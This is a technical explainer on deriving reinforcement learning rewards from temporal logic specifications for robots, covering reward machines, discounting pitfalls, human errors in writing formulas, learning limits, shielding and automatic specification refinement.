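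Adding up scores at every step can also bring back loitering. With the version that only checks whether the condition holds, a robot that stays in the target region for five steps scores about five times as much as one that stays for one. A policy that reaches the region in only 30% of runs but stays for five steps can therefore outscore one that reaches it in 99% of runs but stays for one. Exact robustness and a large β limit this effect. At β = 50, staying for 200 steps adds no more to the score than an extra 0.11 of robustness would. But Aksaray and colleagues note that a larger β slows learning.

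The main obstacle for longer tasks is that the state has to include more past positions, so the number of possible states grows quickly. For the patrol with two-step windows, the state has to include the last three positions, which turns 16 cells into 676 possible histories. Including six positions on the same grid would give 217,156. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the method did poorly on their patrol when they extended the window by a few steps, and they could not run it on the 25-by-25 grid.

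### Clocks instead of full histories

Bozkurt and colleagues reduce the memory needed by recording only which requirements are pending and for how long. Suppose a robot has to return to a central region within 30 steps each time it visits a target. Their reward machine starts a clock at each visit and keeps a list of the clocks. It divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements it is tracking, and the robot's reward at each step is proportional to the weight on those it currently satisfies. The robot earns nothing for a requirement while its clock is running. If the robot returns in time, it starts earning that requirement's share of the reward again. Otherwise, it loses that share permanently.

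The machine also accounts for the robot's distance from a boundary. In one example, a robot exactly on the boundary counts as 50% inside the region, and a robot 0.1 units inside counts as 60% inside. This encourages the robot to leave a margin without using robustness as the reward.

The method was tested in five simulations: balancing a pole on a cart and controlling four kinds of robot arm or hand. In each, a horizontal position had to go above 3 and later below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version added the 30-step rule. The comparison learners received the current robustness as a reward at every step. For memory, they had either the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements or a neural network designed to remember past inputs.

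In each of five training runs of 400,000 steps, the learner using the reward machine learned to complete the easier task in nearly all simulations. The comparison learners did worse in four of the five runs. Adding the 30-step rule lowered their success considerably, while the learner using the reward machine still succeeded nearly every time. A version without distance from boundaries succeeded about as often but left smaller margins, which suggests that the distance information mainly improved the quality of successful attempts.

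The experiment changed the reward and the memory together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The machine's list also has limited space, 50 entries in these tests. When the list is full, the machine drops new clocks along with their weight, and the robot permanently loses that part of its reward. A return of 1, the highest possible, guarantees that the robot always satisfies the formula, but a lower return generally gives only a lower bound on its chance of success.

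Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the reward machine simple and use formulas to detect the events that move it between states. In their first test, a robot had to pick up a key and then open a door on grids of increasing size. On a 12-by-12 grid, the robot with the reward machine averaged 0.98 over five runs, compared with 0.20 for ordinary learning, about what one successful run in five would give. On a 7-by-7 grid, both scored 0.97. The event formulas checked little more than whether the robot had the key and had opened the door, so this is evidence for rewarding stages of a task rather than for robustness.

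The second test shows that loitering can return when a designer attaches rewards to a machine by hand. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A and then stay in region B. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some of the ten training runs ended with a cart that stayed near A and earned about 800 per episode, while successful carts earned about 3,000. Since going on to B earned more, these learners had got stuck rather than found a loophole.

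The researchers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row, counting from some point between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, the cart learned to reach B in all ten runs. The rule can't end a 500-step episode before step 400, so it removes at most a fifth of the steps on which a stuck cart could earn reward. To write it, the designer had to know what being stuck looks like, as with the penalty for the inspection robot that turned back and forth.

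### Grading conditions from 0 to 1

Adalat and Belardinelli avoid mismatched units by making each detector output a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A pole that may tilt by up to 0.209 radians, for example, scores 1 when upright, 0.5 at half that angle and 0 at the limit. "Not" subtracts the number from 1, and the other operators take the highest or lowest value, as in signal temporal logic. A program called a monitor updates the formula's value after each move and gives it to the robot as a reward. If the robot breaks a safety rule, the monitor replaces every later reward with a fixed penalty or zero.

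They compared these graded rewards with true-or-false rewards from similar formulas and with the hand-written rewards that came with 12 standard simulations. The table gives the average share of the task completed during training in six of those simulations.

| Simulation | Hand-written | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
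| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (grid) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation (grid) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt (grid) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

Graded rewards helped most where a simple measurement, such as an angle, tracks progress well. They made little difference on grids, where Adalat and Belardinelli often used true-or-false conditions because grid distances ignore obstacles. Graded rewards beat true-or-false rewards in 11 of the 12 simulations, but hand-written rewards beat graded ones in nine.

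The measure of success was graded, which may have favoured the graded rewards. For the pole on a cart, it was the average of the same two numbers that the detectors output. The hand-written rewards also had an advantage, because some of them, unlike the detectors, used information that the learner couldn't observe.

Using the monitor's value as the reward at every step can also make loitering the best policy. For "eventually at the dock", the value is the robot's closest approach so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the robot stops at 0.9 and γ is 0.99, waiting there forever has a return of 90. Arriving earns only 1 if it ends the episode. As with a closeness term, the remedy is either to let the episode continue after arrival or to reward only the change in the value.

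### Keeping the reward sparse

Olivieri and colleagues keep the success-or-failure reward but get more information from each attempt. They reuse each move for every memory state, as with reward machines, and combine this with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. Together, the two methods produce successful examples for every stage of the task, even if the robot has never completed the whole task.

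The experiments used a simulated car on four parking tasks, with 20 runs for each method. Ordinary learning on the product model usually struggled, and it failed completely on the harder tasks. Reusing moves for every memory state helped when the automaton was complicated but did little when the goal was hard to find. Hindsight replay helped when the main difficulty was finding the goal, but its results varied more between tasks. Combining the two performed best or nearly best on all four tasks and was the only method that learned the hardest one.

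The car still earns its reward only for satisfying the formula, so it has no intermediate rewards to collect repeatedly and no distance left over when time runs out. The method needs extra computing and storage, because an automaton with five memory states adds ten artificial attempts to the training data for each real one.

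## What a formal specification does not guarantee

A robot that satisfies a formal specification every time may still do the wrong thing if the designer wrote the wrong formula. Even when the formula is right, a reward derived from it may favour a policy that satisfies the formula less often than another would, and a faulty detector may report success when the robot has failed.

### Writing the wrong formula

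Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, measured how often people misread and miswrite linear temporal logic. They first had 90 students write and answer questions to find out which questions exposed mistakes, then gave the most revealing ones to three other groups. The researchers in the table worked mainly in formal methods or machine learning, and all had encountered the logic before.

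| Group | Wrong when turning English into a formula | Wrong when turning a formula into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, the formula G (not bump or X reverse) requires a robot to back away after every bump. Without the G, which means "always", the formula applies only to the first step, so a robot that hits a shelf on its second step and keeps pushing still satisfies it.

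Other people wrongly added an "always". To express that a red light stays on for a while and then goes off, several wrote (G red) U (not red). "Always red" rules out the light going off, so if the light starts out red, no sequence of events can satisfy the formula, and a robot trained on it would never earn a reward.

The "until" operator (U) also caused confusion. The formula (not shelf) U dock requires the robot to reach the dock, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 showed signs of believing that the second event need never happen. On their reading, a robot could satisfy the formula by staying in its corner.

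These rates probably overstate everyday errors, since the questions were chosen to be tricky and participants checked only that their formulas were well formed, whereas software can also show which runs a formula allows. Some of the English was also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it has to switch from off to on, and 18 of the students' answers fitted a sensible reading that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. But the researchers who took part, who are more like the people who specify robot tasks, still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong.

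### Approving the wrong formula

A second person could check the formula before training. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 adults could do this, 13 of whom knew formal methods. Each person judged 30 cases from a simulated game of capture the flag. Each case had a small grid with the players' positions and a signal temporal logic formula that restricted the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the formula would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

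Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a robot, mistaking an invalid formula for a valid one is the dangerous kind of error, because it means approving a formula that permits a crash.

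Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference to participants' performance, though they preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone other than its own authors.

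The participants were new to the task, and a designer who knows the robot would probably do better. But the formulas had at most 49 symbols, which is short for a robot's full set of rules.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside the formula, or asking which of several formulas is valid instead of whether one is. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) removes the need to write a formula. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, when able, answers questions in plain language, and a program searches for a formula that fits the answers. The paper gives an example of a search for a robot that picks up and delivers objects, starting from two labelled runs, but a simulated user gave the answers, so the example doesn't show how reliably people would answer. People may do fairly well, because when Greenman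 and colleagues asked the 57 students whether a particular run satisfied a formula, only about one answer in eight showed a misconception.

### Formulas that an idle robot satisfies

Suppose the designer wants every parcel the robot picks up to reach the dock, and writes G (not parcel or F dock). Littman and colleagues list this pattern, in which one event must always lead to another, among the standard kinds of task. But a robot that never picks up a parcel always satisfies the formula. If a robot that makes deliveries crashes on 1% of its trips, it satisfies the formula less often, so the policy most likely to satisfy the formula is to leave the parcels alone.

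Adding "and F parcel" fixes this by requiring at least one pickup. The designer can find such gaps before training by running the automaton on a robot that stands still, just as they might compare the returns for arriving, crashing and standing still under a numeric reward. An idle robot should satisfy a pure safety rule such as "never enter C", but if it also satisfies the whole task, the specification is missing a requirement.

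### Translation by language models

A language model can translate an instruction into temporal logic so that the user does not have to write the formula, but any ambiguity in the instruction remains. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes one such system, LIMP, which also matches phrases in the instruction to objects the robot can see. A planner then builds behaviour that satisfies the formula.

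The plan is guaranteed to be correct only if the translation, the matching of phrases to objects, and the model of the robot's actions are all correct. If the user says "the box by the door" and the system matches the phrase to the wrong box, the robot will carry out a provably correct plan with that box. The paper's proposed remedy is to inspect the translated formula and the map of matched objects. The map should be easy to check by eye, but the experiment by Siu and colleagues gives little reason to trust an inspection of the formula.

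*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines translation with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on earlier examples to bound the error rate on new ones. The bound holds only if the new instructions resemble the earlier ones, so an owner who phrases requests unusually could see an error rate above it.

### Discounting favours fast, risky routes

Even with the right formula and perfect detectors, the reward can rank policies wrongly. Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, use a reward that looks strict about violations. The robot loses β on each step until it finishes. If a step violates the formula, it loses β/(1 − γ) instead, and after a success or a violation it neither gains nor loses anything. The possible returns are

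success after n steps: −β(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

violation at any time: −β/(1 − γ)

never finishing: −β/(1 − γ)

The last two are equal because the penalty for a violation is exactly the discounted total of the step costs that the robot would have paid by carrying on forever. So a robot that breaks the rules does no worse than one that never finishes. For a policy that sometimes fails, the average return is

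(β/(1 − γ)) × (E[γⁿ] − 1)

where γⁿ counts as zero in any run that fails. Only E[γⁿ] depends on the policy, so the robot maximises this instead of its chance of success.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can take a short route past a spill. On this route, it reaches its goal in 5 steps 90% of the time and slides into the spill the other 10%. A longer route always succeeds but takes 50 steps.

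| Discount factor | Short route, 0.9 × γ⁵ | Long route, γ⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The robot takes the safe route only if γ is above about 0.998. At γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the robot loses 20 points for a violation. A robot with 50 safe steps ahead would lose 18.5 points even without a violation, so a violation adds only 1.5. This difference shrinks as the number of remaining steps grows, so the reward makes the robot least careful when it is farthest from finishing.

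Taheri and Aksaray avoid this problem because their robot always moves as commanded and can read the true labels of neighbouring cells. They prove that, under those conditions, the best policy never violates the formula and always completes the task, as long as the robot's initial beliefs leave some way to succeed. The preference for risk appears when the floor is slippery or the sensors make mistakes.

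A plain reward of 1 for success has the same effect if it is discounted. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that success on step k is then worth γᵏ. With a higher γ, the problem still occurs in larger buildings. If the safe route took 500 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9998 to avoid this.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without knowing the transition probabilities, no program can turn "reach the goal" or "stay safe" into a discounted reward for which every near-optimal policy is also near-optimal for the task. For tasks that end, the designer can avoid this problem by dropping the discount and fixing a time limit.

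### Rewards for endless tasks

Patrols have no time limit, so an undiscounted reward for each visit adds up to infinity for any robot that keeps patrolling. The average reward per step stays finite, but it measures how often the robot visits, not whether it keeps visiting. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always makes progress every ten steps with one that makes progress on every step in half of its runs and never in the others. The first always satisfies the formula, but its average reward is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

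According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues were the first to propose temporal logic for this kind of learning, in 2014. They used a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of lists, each pair containing a list of "good" moves and a list of "bad" moves. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it makes good moves infinitely often and eventually stops making bad ones. The reward used one pair at a time, adding points for good moves and deducting points for bad ones. They claimed that if some policy was certain to succeed, then with the right pair, a large enough deduction and a γ close enough to 1, the best policy under the reward would also be certain to succeed.

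Hahn and colleagues disproved this with a robot on four cells arranged in a square. The robot starts in one corner and must end up staying permanently in one of the two adjacent corners, without ever entering the opposite one. It can either rest or go, and going moves it at random to one of the two adjacent cells. A robot that goes once and then rests always succeeds.

The trouble is that each pair in the automaton covers only one of the two acceptable corners. A robot rewarded for settling in the left corner gains nothing by resting in the right one, so if it lands there, it goes again. Half of the time this takes it back to the start, and half of the time it takes it into the forbidden corner. If x is its chance of reaching the left corner from the start, then

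x = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)x

so x is 2/3. The robot enters the forbidden corner in one run out of three, although it could have avoided it every time. Using the other pair gives the same result, and changing the size of the reward or the deduction doesn't help.

The correction by Hahn and colleagues uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton instead. It has a single list of accepting moves, and a run succeeds if it makes moves from that list infinitely often, so there is no pair to choose. After each accepting move, the episode has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending with a reward of 1. A robot that patrols forever is certain to receive the reward eventually, however slowly it moves, while one that gets stuck at the start of half its runs receives it only half the time.

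Hahn and colleagues prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. If some policy is certain to succeed, any ζ works in theory, but the learner may still have trouble telling good policies from bad ones. Suppose a route offers 20 accepting moves and then a dead end. A robot that takes this route collects the reward 88% of the time at ζ = 0.9 but only 2% of the time at ζ = 0.999. In a test with a similar route, a Q-learning robot rated the dead end as highly as the right route when ζ was low, even after 20,000 episodes.

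A high ζ greatly delays the reward. At ζ = 0.999, the robot makes 1,000 accepting moves on average before it receives any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that this requires long training episodes and offers a reshaped reward that behaves like a discount applied unevenly.

Other researchers use "eventual discounting", which reduces the value of each visit according to the number of earlier visits, not the time between them. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives an example in which one action always leads to success and another leads to permanent failure 1% of the time, yet ordinary discounting favours the risky one. Eventual discounting ranks the two actions correctly, but it gives the robot no reason to hurry between visits.

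Many of these rewards match the formula only at settings that the designer can't identify in advance. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) examines a common one with two discount factors, both of which must be set as close to 1 as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) avoids such settings by using a reward machine for which the policies with the highest long-run average reward are also optimal for the formula. This method guarantees that a learner will find those policies in the limit, but not within any particular amount of training.

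### How much practice is enough

With ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms are guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, within a number of moves that can be calculated in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no algorithm can have this guarantee for most temporal logic formulas. Alur and colleagues independently proved the same for the objectives of reaching a goal and staying safe.

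An example adapted from Yang and colleagues shows why. A robot faces a closed door and two levers. Each pull of the first lever opens the door with probability p, and each pull of the second jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The task is "eventually open". The robot is certain to succeed if it keeps pulling the first lever and certain to fail if it keeps pulling the second.

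Until something happens to the door, the robot can only guess which lever is which. To limit its chance of choosing badly to δ, it needs at least

log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

practice pulls. For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 pulls if p is 0.01 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of pulls is certain to be enough.

A discounted reward avoids this difficulty because it makes the choice unimportant. At γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, a reward of 1 for opening the door is worth only about 0.0001 to a robot that always pulls the right lever, so a robot that chooses the wrong one loses very little. Under the formula, the same mistake loses all the credit, because opening the door still earns full credit after a million pulls.

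The limit does not apply to formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "reach the dock within 180 steps." It does apply to "eventually reach the dock," so it affects ordinary deliveries as well as endless patrols. It also applies to "never enter C," because a route that seems safe after a million steps might still have a tiny chance of failure on each step, which would make failure certain over an endless run.

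Littman and colleagues propose a version of the logic in which each operator expires at a random time. "Always" then means "for a random number of steps", such as 100 on average. A one-in-a-million chance of violating the requirement at each step lowers the probability of satisfying it by only about 0.0001, so the learner doesn't need to detect that chance. But the specification no longer requires the robot to stay safe forever.

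Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on an environment like the one with the levers. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed far more practice to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. This is a worst case. On a floor where the robot slips one time in ten, it can learn most of what matters in a few hundred moves. Guarantees also become possible again if the designer knows the smallest probability in the environment.

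Palasamudram and colleagues use this fact even when the smallest probability is unknown. Their algorithm assumes that it is at least 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and trains for longer at each stage. They prove that after some finite stage, every policy it produces is optimal. On standard test problems, it produced optimal policies quickly. However, the designer can't tell when the algorithm has reached that stage, and so can't tell when to stop. The proof also assumes a finite number of states. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists continuous positions and movements, which real robots have, as future work.

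### Faulty detectors and incomplete maps

An automaton can turn a momentary detector error into a permanent one. Suppose the robot has to visit A and then B, and the detector falsely reports A on one step in a thousand. Over 180 steps, there is a 16% chance of at least one false report. A false report changes the memory state to "A visited", which never changes back, so the robot goes on to B and earns the full reward without having been to A. Falsely detecting the forbidden region C would permanently mark the episode as a failure.

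The designer can reduce such errors by requiring two readings in a row, for example by replacing A in the formula with "A and X A". If the errors are independent, which is a strong assumption, the chance of a false visit in 180 steps falls to about 0.02%. But if a shiny panel looks like A from one position, the detector will be wrong on every step that the robot spends there, and a learner that finds the position can keep returning to it. Requiring two readings is dangerous for the spill at C, because a robot that crosses it in one step would not be counted as failing.

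Incomplete maps are less of a problem if the robot can correct them as it moves. Taheri and Aksaray give their robot a probability for each label in each cell, such as a 20% chance that a cell is the pickup point. The robot learns the true labels of nearby cells along the way and plans again when they differ from its estimates.

Taheri and Aksaray compared their method with an earlier planner on 500 simulated 6-by-6 maps, in which the robot had to find a pickup point and then a delivery point. The earlier planner treated labels as temporary, so its robot would wait at a cell where it expected the pickup point for the label to appear. It finished on only 139 maps. When Taheri and Aksaray let it update its beliefs, it finished on all 500, as their own method did, so most of the benefit came from correcting the map. Their method took 9.75 steps on average, and the updated planner took 10.67.

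The robot always reads nearby labels correctly, so these results don't show how well the method works with a faulty detector. In a test with a real drone, Taheri and Aksaray marked the locations with printed tags that a camera can identify reliably. A spill on a storeroom floor would be harder to recognise.

### Combining rules with preferences

A formula that is either satisfied or not gives no credit for partial success. If the task is to deliver three parcels, a robot that delivers all three half the time and none otherwise scores higher than one that always delivers two. A designer who cares about partial success, comfort or speed can use an ordinary reward alongside the formula.

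Jiang and colleagues, who planned for both together, also describe an approach that works like a limit on collisions, in which the robot maximises the ordinary reward while keeping its score on the mandatory task above a threshold. For example, the designer might require a 99% chance of satisfying the formula and choose the smoothest policy that achieves it. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but a 99% success rate is easier to judge than a penalty of 5 or 1,000. The robot may also fall below the threshold many times while learning.

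Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2018, is meant to prevent violations during training as well. A separate program checks each action that the learner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. In outline:

1. The designer writes the safety rule and supplies a model of which states can follow each action.
2. The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which all actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
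3. While the robot learns or works, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. The learner is free to choose among the others by its ordinary reward.

The second step matters because an action can be harmless now and still leave the robot with no safe way to continue. Suppose a robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and it is moving at one cell per step with two free cells between it and a spill. Speeding up would carry it two cells, to the edge of the spill. It could then slow down only to one cell per step, so its next move would take it into the spill. The shield therefore blocks speeding up, even though that move would not itself enter the spill.

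A shield is only as reliable as its model of the robot. If the wheels slip farther than the model allows, the robot can slide into the spill while taking only actions the shield permits. If the model allows for every possible slip, the shield may block every way forward and leave the robot stuck. The designer can permit actions whose risk is below a threshold, but then has to choose the threshold. A shield also doesn't make the robot reach its destination, so the delivery reward still needs the same checks as any other reward.

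### Correct formulas that are too coarse to learn from

A formula can be correct and still guide the learner poorly. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example with nine rooms, in which a robot has to reach a middle region and then a goal. Part of the middle region is a trap that the robot can't leave. The formula is correct, since a trapped robot never reaches the goal and so never satisfies it. But a learner that trains on one stage at a time counts any arrival in the middle region as a success, even in the trap. A count of the remaining stages would also be misleading, because it treats reaching any part of the region as progress.

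Their program, AutoSpec, looks for such problems and changes the specification. It works on tasks made up of stages, each of which requires the robot to reach one region from another while staying in a safe area. The learner trains a policy for each stage. If a policy succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four changes in turn:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that the robot has managed to reach, and removes from the safe area the places that led to violations.
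2. It adds a waypoint between the two regions.
3. It shrinks the starting region to the places from which the robot has succeeded. In the nine rooms, this cuts out the trap.
4. It looks for another route to the target through other regions in the specification.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the required level, then retrains the policies. In experiments by Ambadkar and colleagues, learners using AutoSpec solved tasks that existing methods could not.

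AutoSpec comes with a proof that any run that satisfies the changed specification also satisfies the original one, so a change can't loosen the requirements on the robot. The reverse doesn't hold, so a change may rule out good routes. For example, AutoSpec removes unsafe places by drawing a boundary around the last steps of failed runs, and that boundary may enclose a safe passage. AutoSpec also needs runs to learn from, and it skips any stage for which the learner has produced no policy.

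The proof compares the new specification only with the old one. If the designer left out an "always" or forgot to mention the spill, AutoSpec will make the wrong task easier to learn.
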